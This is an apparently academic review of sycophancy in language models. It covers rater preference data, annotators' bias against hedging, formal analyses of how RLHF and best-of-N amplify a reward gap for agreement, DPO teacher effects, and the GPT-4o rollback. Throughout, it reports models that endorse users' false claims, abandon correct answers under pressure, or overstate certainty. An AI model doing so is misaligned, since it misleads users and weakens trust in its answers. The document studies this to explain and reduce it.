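One explanation for the differences between the datasets, proposed by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, is that the raters had different tasks. Chatbot Arena's voters are users of the platform who pick the reply they personally prefer, so a reply that disagrees may be disagreeing with them. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values, which may have encouraged its annotators to think about what a good reply would be rather than which one they liked.

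The effect of high stakes is consistent with this. As the user's claim became more consequential, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed close to zero in Community Alignment. People may want support most when a matter is important to them, whereas someone playing a user may become more careful.

But the datasets differ in too many other ways for this to settle the question. They contain different mixtures of claims, and the replies come from different models. Community Alignment also has far more ties, which makes any preference harder to detect. To isolate the rater's role, researchers would have to ask both the person who made the claim and a stranger to rate the same pair of replies.

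Raters preferred agreement more strongly when the user had shown little openness to being contradicted. A user's resistance to disagreement is not evidence for their claim, so Bayes' rule gives the model no reason to concede more to that user than to an open-minded one. If these preferences carry over into training, the model could learn to concede more to stubborn users.

People who are personally involved in a dispute rate agreement highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a personal conflict. Other Reddit users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either supported the poster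 or sided with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

Participants who received support rated the quality of the reply 9% to 15% higher. In the first experiment and in the live chat, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. Their trust in the model's ability was 6% to 8% higher, and their trust in its integrity was 6% to 9% higher. On the seven-point scale for quality, the difference was about 0.5 points in the live chat and 0.6 to 0.9 points in the imagined conflicts. Participants therefore preferred support even when they only imagined being the user, which makes it harder to attribute HH-RLHF's small gap on invalid moral claims to its raters only playing a role.

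The replies also changed the beliefs of the people rating them. Supported participants considered themselves more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and by 25% in their own. When they then rated the replies, some were approving of advice that had just persuaded them. Many described the supportive model as "objective" or "fair". A rater persuaded this way cannot easily notice that a model has agreed too readily, because its agreement is now part of why they think the model is right.

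In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants rated the supposed person higher, but the reply's support changed their view of the conflict about as much either way. A warm, informal style did not alter this effect either.

These experiments compared support with disapproval and had no neutral condition. When the researchers tried neutral replies, participants often took them as support. The results therefore cannot show whether people reward agreement or punish criticism. If raters mainly dislike criticism, a model trained on their ratings could avoid lower ratings by saying less about a mistaken claim, without endorsing it. Each participant also rated only one reply or conversation, so the results do not show how likely someone would be to choose the agreeable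 reply from a pair.

### Hedged and confident answers

A well-calibrated assistant often has to say that it is unsure, but raters appear to dislike this. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined preference datasets and found that annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Lamparth and colleagues cite a paper by Ibrahim and others for the same conclusion.

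Hedging makes an answer less useful to someone who wants to act on it. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw trivia questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and chose to look it up about 90% of the time when the opening expressed uncertainty. They relied on plain openings that expressed neither, such as "The answer is", almost as often as on explicit assurances, so a model can seem certain just by leaving out expressions of doubt.

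Some penalty for hedging is reasonable. Zhou and colleagues also put multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, and 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those that expressed uncertainty. A rater with no other information should therefore trust the confident answer more. But 47% of the confident answers were wrong, so raters who treat confidence as a guarantee trust it far too much.

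Confident wording can also make raters miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make five models answer in different tones. One instruction asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, as if from an expert, and another for a cautious and uncertain one. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 of these to estimate the true number of errors.

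The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with no special instruction, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, and so contained fewer statements that could be false. (These comparisons leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.) The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their checks are not entirely independent, but it is hard to see how that alone would reverse which kind of answer had more errors.

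Other raters scored the overall quality of the same answers. Quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, which could be because an assertive tone makes an answer seem better or because a good answer comes across as assertive.

In an earlier part of the same study, one group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, while another group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered it much less. Raters' judgements of one quality also affected their judgements of another. When Hosking and colleagues showed them a text that answered a completely different request, they rightly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it. Checking facts takes more effort than forming a general impression of a text.

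Most new evidence justifies only a partial change of belief, and an assistant that reports a partial change honestly will usually hedge. If raters prefer the same answer without the hedge, they favour replies that overstate the evidence, which is a separate problem from favouring agreement.

### The state of the rater

All of these studies treat a rater's preferences as fixed. In practice the same person may judge differently after hours of tiring or distressing work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that such changes could bias a whole dataset. They rewrite the Bradley-Terry model so that the score of a reply depends on the rater's state, s, as well as on the reply:

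P(A preferred to B) = average over s of σ( r(A, s) − r(B, s) )

Suppose, with invented numbers, that rested raters prefer an honest correction to a comforting agreement 60% of the time, and exhausted raters only 45%. If exhausted raters supply 40% of the labels, the correction wins 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 54% of comparisons. The reward model then learns a reward difference of 0.16 in favour of the correction. With only rested raters, the difference would be 0.41.

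Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only measure the 54% more precisely. Random lapses tend to cancel out across a large dataset, but a lasting shift in one direction does not. Checking whether raters agree could also miss the problem, since people who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but report no data from raters. Testing some of the predictions requires data that only developers hold, and public datasets seldom record how long a rater had been working or what they had seen before. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from ranking ordinary replies. It is plausible that tired people prefer comforting answers,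 but so far this is only a reason to collect better records.

### Ratings of a change of mind

None of the studies described here asked raters to judge a change of mind. Sharma and colleagues compared replies on 23 features, none of which recorded whether a reply revised something the assistant had said earlier. They also tested how often assistants abandon an answer when a user challenges it, but nobody rated the resulting replies. Hosking and colleagues included contradiction among their ten errors, but they defined it as inconsistency within a single answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list giving way under pressure as one form of sycophancy, but their agreeability score measures the position a reply takes, not how far the model moved to reach it.

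In the third experiment of Cheng and colleagues' preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants gave a model new information over eight rounds of live chat, but the researchers had fixed the model's verdict in advance. They instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Neither was meant to take into account what the participant said. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would have rated a model that partly changed its view in response to new information.

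Raters see only the reply, which limits what anyone can infer from ratings about how models update their beliefs. Evidence that raters like agreement suggests pressure on the model's final position, but it does not show whether raters would notice or mind how far the model had to move to reach it.

In the Danube example, the user's objection should raise the assistant's belief only from 0.20 to 0.27. An honest reply would still disagree with the user but admit slightly more doubt, and raters tend to mark down both disagreement and doubt. A full concession would please the user, while a flat refusal to reconsider would sound confident. If raters apply the same tastes to a change of mind, the findings suggest they will favour large changes or none over the small ones that weak evidence usually calls for.

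Raters who see the whole conversation may have different preferences from those who see only one reply. They might distrust an assistant that reverses itself, or admire one that admits a mistake. Researchers could test this by showing raters an assistant's first answer, an objection from someone whose reliability the raters know, and several replies that differ only in how much the assistant changes its position. Half the raters would have raised the objection themselves, and the other half would have had no part in it.

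## How a bias in ratings becomes a bias in the model

Raters chose the more agreeable reply in only 59% of untied comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. A model trained on such comparisons can still agree with users much more often than that, because optimisation magnifies small differences in reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when optimisation makes a model more sycophantic.

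### How training reweights answers

In RLHF, a smaller penalty β lets the model move further from the starting model in pursuit of reward, so k = 1/β measures what Shapira and colleagues call optimisation pressure. At the exact optimum, each answer y has the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(k × r(y)) / Z

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and Z is the average of exp(k × r) over the starting model's answers. The optimal model gives the same answers as the starting model, but in different proportions.

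Now take a prompt in which the user states something false. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the claim and 0 for any other answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(k × r)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's answers. It is positive, and agreement rises, exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average weight than the others. The proof starts from the new agreement rate, which is the average of A × exp(k × r)/Z over the starting model's answers. The weights exp(k × r)/Z average 1, so subtracting the old agreement rate leaves the covariance. The same formula works for any measurable property of an answer, such as its length or whether it hedges.

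For a yes/no property, the covariance reduces to a comparison of two averages. Let p be the starting agreement rate, m₁ the average of exp(k × r) among agreeing answers, and m₀ the average among the rest. Then

change in the agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Put another way, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over a correction 60% of the time, and nothing else about the answers affects their choice. The reward model then scores agreement higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41. At a pressure of 5 (β = 0.2), m₁/m₀ is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. If the starting model agreed 30% of the time, its odds of agreeing rise from 0.43 to 3.25, which is an agreement rate of about 76%. The table gives the result for other starting rates and pressures.

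| Starting agreement rate | Pressure 1 | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.75% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 37% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

Training changes little when the starting model almost never agrees with the user, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model confident in its own knowledge, regardless of the user's view, is therefore barely affected. But this protection weakens as pressure grows. At a pressure of 10, the same 60% preference raises a 1% agreement rate to 37%.

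The formula also applies to updating. If the model answers only yes or no, its agreement rate is the probability it gives to the user's answer, and therefore its belief in the user's claim. Suppose the starting model responds correctly to the objection about the Danube, raising its belief from 0.20 to 0.27. Training at a pressure of 5 on the same 60% preference would raise that to 0.74. In log-odds, the correct weight for the user's remark was 0.41, and training added about 2.0. It would add the same amount toward the user's answer if the user took the opposite side or were less reliable, because the raters' preference in this example depends only on whether the model's answer agrees with the user's.

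### Weak and strong pressure

When the pressure is low, exp(k × r) is close to 1 + k × r, and the formula simplifies to

change in the agreement rate ≈ k × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing)

The direction of the change then depends only on the gap between two average scores. In the example, a pressure of 0.1 gives a change of 0.1 × 0.21 × 0.41, or about 0.9 percentage points.

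At higher pressure, average scores can wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correction scores 0, apart from a few corrections with a very high score. If 1% of corrections score 5, agreement has the higher average score, and a pressure of 0.5 raises the agreement rate from 30% to 39%. But at a pressure of 2, the rate falls to about 1%, because the model now mostly writes those few high-scoring corrections.

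Developers can also use a reward model without any training, by sampling N answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N. An answer is kept only if the other N − 1 all score lower. If U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, this happens with probability U to the power N − 1. The change in the agreement rate is

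N × Cov(A, U^(N − 1))

Best-of-N depends only on how answers rank, so the size of a score difference doesn't matter. In the worked example, agreeing answers always outscore corrections. With four samples, the kept answer is a correction only if all four are corrections. If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, that happens 24% of the time, so the agreement rate rises to 76%, the same as under training at a pressure of 5. It would still be 76% if raters preferred agreement only 51% of the time, provided the reward model had learned that preference exactly.

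### From raters' choices to reward

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a non-agreeing one. For each such pair, take the probability P that a rater prefers the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias, B, as the average over these pairs:

B = average of log[P / (1 − P)]

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, B equals the gap in average reward. Under these conditions, weak optimization pressure increases agreement exactly when B is positive.

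This bias favours whatever the user believes, so it can raise the ratings of responses that agree with users on either side of an argument. A dataset with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users, for instance, would not cancel it out, and could still train a reward model to give agreement higher scores.

B is an average of log-odds, and it can have a different sign from the ordinary win rate. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is about −0.09 because the answers that almost always lose have large negative log-odds. The win rates reported for human preference datasets therefore aren't enough to determine whether a reward model will favor agreement or correction.

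A negative B gives little protection in this example, though. Agreement falls only if the pressure is below about 0.1. At a pressure of 5, agreement rises from 30% to about 75%, almost as high as it would be without the bad answers, because training removes the bad agreeing answers and leaves the ones that raters liked.

Real choices often don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. A rater might prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, which no set of scores can reproduce. For such cases, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result. If ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices between agreeing and non-agreeing answers, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then the reward gap is at least

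B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 2 percentage points, the correction is 0.22, so a B of 0.41 guarantees a positive gap. If the average error is 4 points, the correction is 0.44, and the same B no longer guarantees one.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may believe the misconception in the prompt. They did not test this.

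### Tests on public reward models

The theorems describe what happens if reward models favour agreement with false claims. To find out how often reward models do this, Shapira and colleagues used questions that Sharma and colleagues assembled to test for sycophancy. In one type of prompt, a user asks, for example, whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that they think the answer is yes but aren't sure. In another, the user challenges the assistant's previous answer and asks whether it is sure.

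For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. Answers that corrected the user had the higher average score on most prompts, but answers that agreed with the user scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share of prompts where agreement scored higher was similar across the reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

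A preference for style may account for part of this gap, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not control for length or sentiment. The instruction to support the user also told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which probably made those answers more confident and encouraging.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a test in which style has less room to affect the scores, because the answers being compared are single short sentences. The test took questions on which a reward model had scored the right answer higher and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. Five public reward models then scored the wrong answer higher 22% to 55% of the time on general knowledge questions, and 25% to 87% of the time on mathematics word problems. Size did make a difference within one family, where an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen model switched to the wrong answer less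 often than the 0.6-billion-parameter version on all four sets of questions.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the reward gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by whether the reward model scored agreement or correction higher, then applied best-of-N to a different language model, which had been through SFT only. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where it scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

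This test is limited because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers, and best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring answer. It does show that a gap earlier measured on answers written to special instructions also held for answers that another model wrote without them.

After reinforcement learning, the SFT model was more sycophantic over the prompt set as a whole. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so this result fits the theory only if the increases in sycophancy outweighed the decreases. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, so it cannot show that the reward gap caused the increase.

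### Behaviour that spreads between prompts

The theorems assume infinite comparison data and training that reaches the exact optimum. They also treat each prompt as a separate problem, as if learning the best answers to one had no effect on the others. Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit of agreeing, learned on prompts where agreement is correct, can carry over to prompts where it isn't.

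Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use an equation from evolutionary biology that allows for this. The Price equation describes how the average level of a trait in a population changes under natural selection. Applied to one training step, with a trait that depends only on the text of the prompt and answer, it becomes

change in the trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the amount of the trait in an answer and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Shapira and colleagues' first theorem is a special case, with the whole of training as a single step and ω = exp(k × r)/Z.

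Soubki and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt suggested an answer, but they rewarded the model only for answering correctly. The share of suggestions that were right varied across training runs, from 10% to 90%. When suggestions are usually right, following them usually earns the reward, so rewarding correctness alone could strengthen the habit of following them. The researchers measured this habit by how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it than when the prompt suggested a different wrong answer.

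Over 100 updates, the sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change in this habit. This was partly expected, because the Price equation is true by definition and ω already includes the result of each update. The match is good evidence that researchers can track a side effect of training from samples, but it doesn't explain why the model generalised as it did. In a simpler simulation with 8,192 pairs of prompts and answers, a trait that the reward ignored rose when its correlation with quality was positive and fell when it was negative. The trait could not spread if no answer had it at the start.

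Prediction requires using the reward in place of ω. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses the covariance between the reward and a feature of the answers to estimate how a change to the reward model will affect the trained model. This estimate requires only samples from the current model and their scores.

### When language models supply the preferences

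Shapira and colleagues say their results support replacing human raters with explicit rules or other models' judgements, which might avoid the raters' biases. But model judges have their own biases, and in at least one comparison they favored sycophancy more than people did.

For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. They used a language model to produce two versions of an answer to each question, which differed mainly in how much they agreed with and praised the user. Three people then chose between the two versions by majority vote.

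People chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Three language models used as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. An even split like the one among people would give a reward model no reward gap to learn. If the reward model learned an 80% preference instead, the gap would be 1.39. At a pressure of 5, that gap would multiply the odds of a sycophantic answer by more than 1,000.

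Four reward models trained on a popular public dataset of comparisons chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but often in different cases. They disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected from random choice. A reward model can therefore look unbiased on average and still reward sycophancy in many cases where people would not.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four other features: length, lists, jargon and vagueness. Averaged over all five features, the correlation with people's choices was −0.12, and the correlation with a reward model's choices was +0.36. The researchers suggest that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. In a sample of that data, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none.

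The sycophantic answers in this study contained a lot of flattery. One example, about exercise, includes the phrase "absolutely right to ask" and calls the user's question insightful. The figures may therefore reflect praise more than giving way on a factual claim. They also come from models released by early 2025, and newer judges could behave differently.

Telling a judge to avoid sycophancy may not stop it from favoring sycophantic answers. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model used Claude's constitution, a statement of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy, to choose between answers. A reward model fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

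### Rubrics that ask for support

A judge's instructions can also favour agreement without mentioning it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with 3,602 values that appear in real conversations with AI systems, such as empathy and social harmony, and picked 20 that seemed especially likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They then asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for each, without mentioning agreement in the request. Some of the criteria encouraged it anyway. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the one for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position.

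Each value also had an opposite rubric that prioritized its reverse. The researchers trained a separate copy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on each of the 40 rubrics. They used GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They then measured how often each model failed to challenge a claim that needed correction.

| Training step | Extra inappropriate agreement under the rubrics that emphasise the value |
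|---|---|
| 10 | +0.34 points |
| 250 | +1.07 points |
| 500 | +1.66 points |
| 1,000 | +2.95 points |

After 1,000 steps, the agreement rate averaged 39.88% for rubrics that emphasised the value and 36.93% for their opposites. A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89%, so about two-thirds of the gap came from the emphasised rubrics raising agreement and the rest from the opposite rubrics lowering it. The emphasised rubric produced the higher rate in all 20 pairs, and the largest difference, nearly 6 points, was for supportiveness.

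In theory, a small but persistent reward for agreement would produce this steady growth, and the gap had not levelled off by the end. But the effect is small compared with the 38% rate under a neutral judge, even though the researchers chose the values to make it as visible as possible. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a badly worded rubric can increase sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice.

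### Sycophancy from neutral comparisons

All the routes described so far require a reward that favours agreement on at least some prompts. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that a model can become more sycophantic even when its preference data don't seem to reward agreement.

OLMo 3 is an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. In one study, each copy answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly and then received a challenge, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert considers the answer wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT, 32% after DPO, and 33% after the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

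The developers had made half of the DPO pairs without any rater. They took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, assuming that the large model's answer would usually be better. The large model also happened to give way to challenges about 22 times as often as the small one. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 had judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained new versions of the SFT model to separate the effects.

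| Training after SFT | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| DPO, the developers' full dataset | 32% |
| DPO, only pairs judged by GPT-4.1 | 21% |
| DPO, only pairs from the two Qwen models | 38% |
| DPO, the same Qwen pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 21% |

The comparisons themselves looked harmless. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Another language model graded every pair for agreement with the user. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the premise was true. Overall, preferred answers agreed with users slightly less often than rejected ones.

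An explanation lies in what DPO learns when each side of every pair comes from a single model. Call the source of the preferred answers C and the source of the rejected answers R. Given two texts, y and y′, the odds that y is the one from C are

[p_C(y) × p_R(y′)] / [p_C(y′) × p_R(y)]

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models give to a text. This has the form of the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward

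r(y) = log[p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

The reward that best fits the labels therefore gives higher scores to anything C is more likely to write than R, whether or not it makes an answer better, so the student learns the difference between these two teachers. The data contain almost no examples of users objecting, so the student must also generalise from how the teachers differ on ordinary prompts to how they differ when a user objects, a step the formula does not cover.

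To test the idea, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six other training methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised it less than half as much, which fits the view that the contrast matters.

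Larger models were often more sycophantic in this study, so some of the correlation might reflect the teachers' general ability. In the OLMo 2 family, however, the smaller teacher was more sycophantic, and preferring its answers produced a more sycophantic student (18%) than preferring the larger teacher's (12%), which supports the researchers' explanation. The Qwen3 results fit that explanation less well. The 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter models switched at similar rates, 7% and 5%, but preferring the larger one's answers produced a student that switched 24% of the time, compared with 7% for the smaller one's. Something other than the teachers' sycophancy must have caused most of that difference.

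The student trained on reversed labels almost never gave way when the user rejected its answer without proposing another, but its accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% to 39%, so it was a damaged model rather than one with better judgement. It also gave way 82% of the time when the user named a particular wrong answer. The original SFT model already gave way to that kind of challenge 97% of the time, and DPO barely changed this. The rise from 12% to 32% therefore concerns challenges that propose no other answer. These usually carry less information than a specific alternative, so a model that updated well would have less reason to change its answer.

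Many examples each contributed a little to the effect. Removing the 60,000 that looked most responsible did not reduce it, and training on about 75,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models was enough to reproduce it. In these experiments, whether DPO increased or reduced sycophancy depended more on which models wrote the answers than on the training method. In Tülu 3, whose developers used GPT-judged pairs of answers from a wide range of models, the sycophancy rate fell from 11% to 7% at the DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in that dataset with those of the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%.

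### The GPT-4o rollback

An update to GPT-4o shows how several reward signals can combine in a deployed product. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

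OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. According to OpenAI, each change looked beneficial when tested individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

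Reward gaps add up, so changes that are safe separately can be harmful together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward is 0.4 higher for correction than for agreement, while the thumbs reward is 0.5 higher for agreement. Adding the thumbs reward at half weight leaves correction ahead by 0.15. Halving the main reward, with no thumbs reward, leaves correction ahead by 0.2. Making both changes puts agreement ahead by 0.05, so further training will increase agreement.

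OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so we do not know how much that reward contributed. The account is still valuable because outsiders rarely learn which rewards a commercial model was trained on, and in this case the developer named user ratings as a likely cause.

OpenAI had not caught the problem before release. None of its formal deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users who tried it seemed to like it. Those trials relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so if users preferred to be agreed with, a more sycophantic model would have looked like an improvement.

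## Deference and capitulation from base model to finished assistant

Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it cannot isolate the effect of preference training, because the assistant has also gone through supervised fine-tuning and often reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Any of these stages could change how the model responds to a user's claims. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers need checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from just before and just after that stage. Few developers release these, so most of the evidence comes from small open models such as OLMo, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3.

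Even comparing checkpoints doesn't completely separate the effects of each training stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that frontier models wrote a sizable part of the SFT data in these open recipes. Those models had already been through preference training, so a habit that raters rewarded at one company could reach another developer's model at the SFT stage. Base models can pick up such habits too. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that Qwen2.5's developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

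### Early measurements of base models

Researchers have disagreed about sycophancy in base models since 2022. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, summarise the early results. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues found the same behaviour in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters. It grew with size, and instruction tuning increased it further. ("Instruction tuning" often means SFT, but many papers use it for everything between the base model and the released one.)

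Also in 2023, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist repeated Perez's test of opinions about language research on OpenAI models. The base models showed little or no sycophancy, and only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

All three tests put the user's opinion in the prompt and measured how often the model agreed. None covered whether a model would drop an answer it had already given.

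### Firmness, push and flip

A model changes its answer only if a claim shifts its preference by more than its original answer's lead over the alternative. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the lead and the shift separately. They gave 13 checkpoints each multiple-choice question twice, once alone and once preceded by a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability of each option letter.

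firmness = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer), on the question alone

push = firmness − the same difference after the suggestion

A flip occurs when the model switches to the suggested answer, which requires a push at least as large as the firmness. The push is the change in the log-odds of the suggested answer against the model's original answer, so it is a weight of evidence.

Suppose the question is which river flows through Bucharest. The correct answer is the Dâmbovița, and the user suggests the Danube. A base model and its tuned version might respond as follows, though the numbers are invented.

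| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| P(Dâmbovița), question alone | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| P(Danube), question alone | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Firmness | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Push from the user's suggestion | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Lead of the Dâmbovița afterwards | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Answer afterwards | Danube | Dâmbovița |

The tuned model gave the user's remark more weight than the base model did, treating it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20 rather than about 7. But only the base model changed its answer, so counting changed answers would make the tuned model look less sycophantic.

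The 13 checkpoints came from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the models trained from it. For OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, the researchers had separate checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and at release. For Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, they had only the base and released models. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base, so the five lineages share four base models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

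Tuning made the models much firmer in their answers. It multiplied the typical lead of a model's answer by a factor of 2 to 20, while accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on three of the four question sets. Model size mattered far less than tuning. With the same plain prompts, the released 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a median lead of 5.0, compared with 3.5 for the 70-billion-parameter base model.

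*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) made a similar split for 56 models from six families and also found that instruction tuning mainly strengthened the initial preference for the true answer. Small tuned models were sometimes easier to flip than their base versions, while large ones were usually harder. The paper mainly compares base models with released ones, so it cannot show which training stage caused these effects.

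### Claims in the prompt

Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models also deferred more to some claims than to others, in much the same order as their tuned descendants. For example, they deferred more when the user insisted on an answer than when the user suggested it, and more to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The researchers picked ten such comparisons and checked them in five model lineages on four sets of questions. In 196 of the 200 cases, the difference went in the same direction in the base and released models.

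Part of this push comes from the mention of an option rather than from anyone's opinion. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses no answer, yet it raised the probability of B, with 50% to 100% of the effect of a professor's statement. In the base models, the user's own opinion added only about 1 to the log-odds beyond the effect of a mention, a likelihood ratio of 2.7. On a question with four options, that would be the correct ratio for a user who is right 48% of the time and whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. That accuracy is a reasonable estimate for someone answering exam questions.

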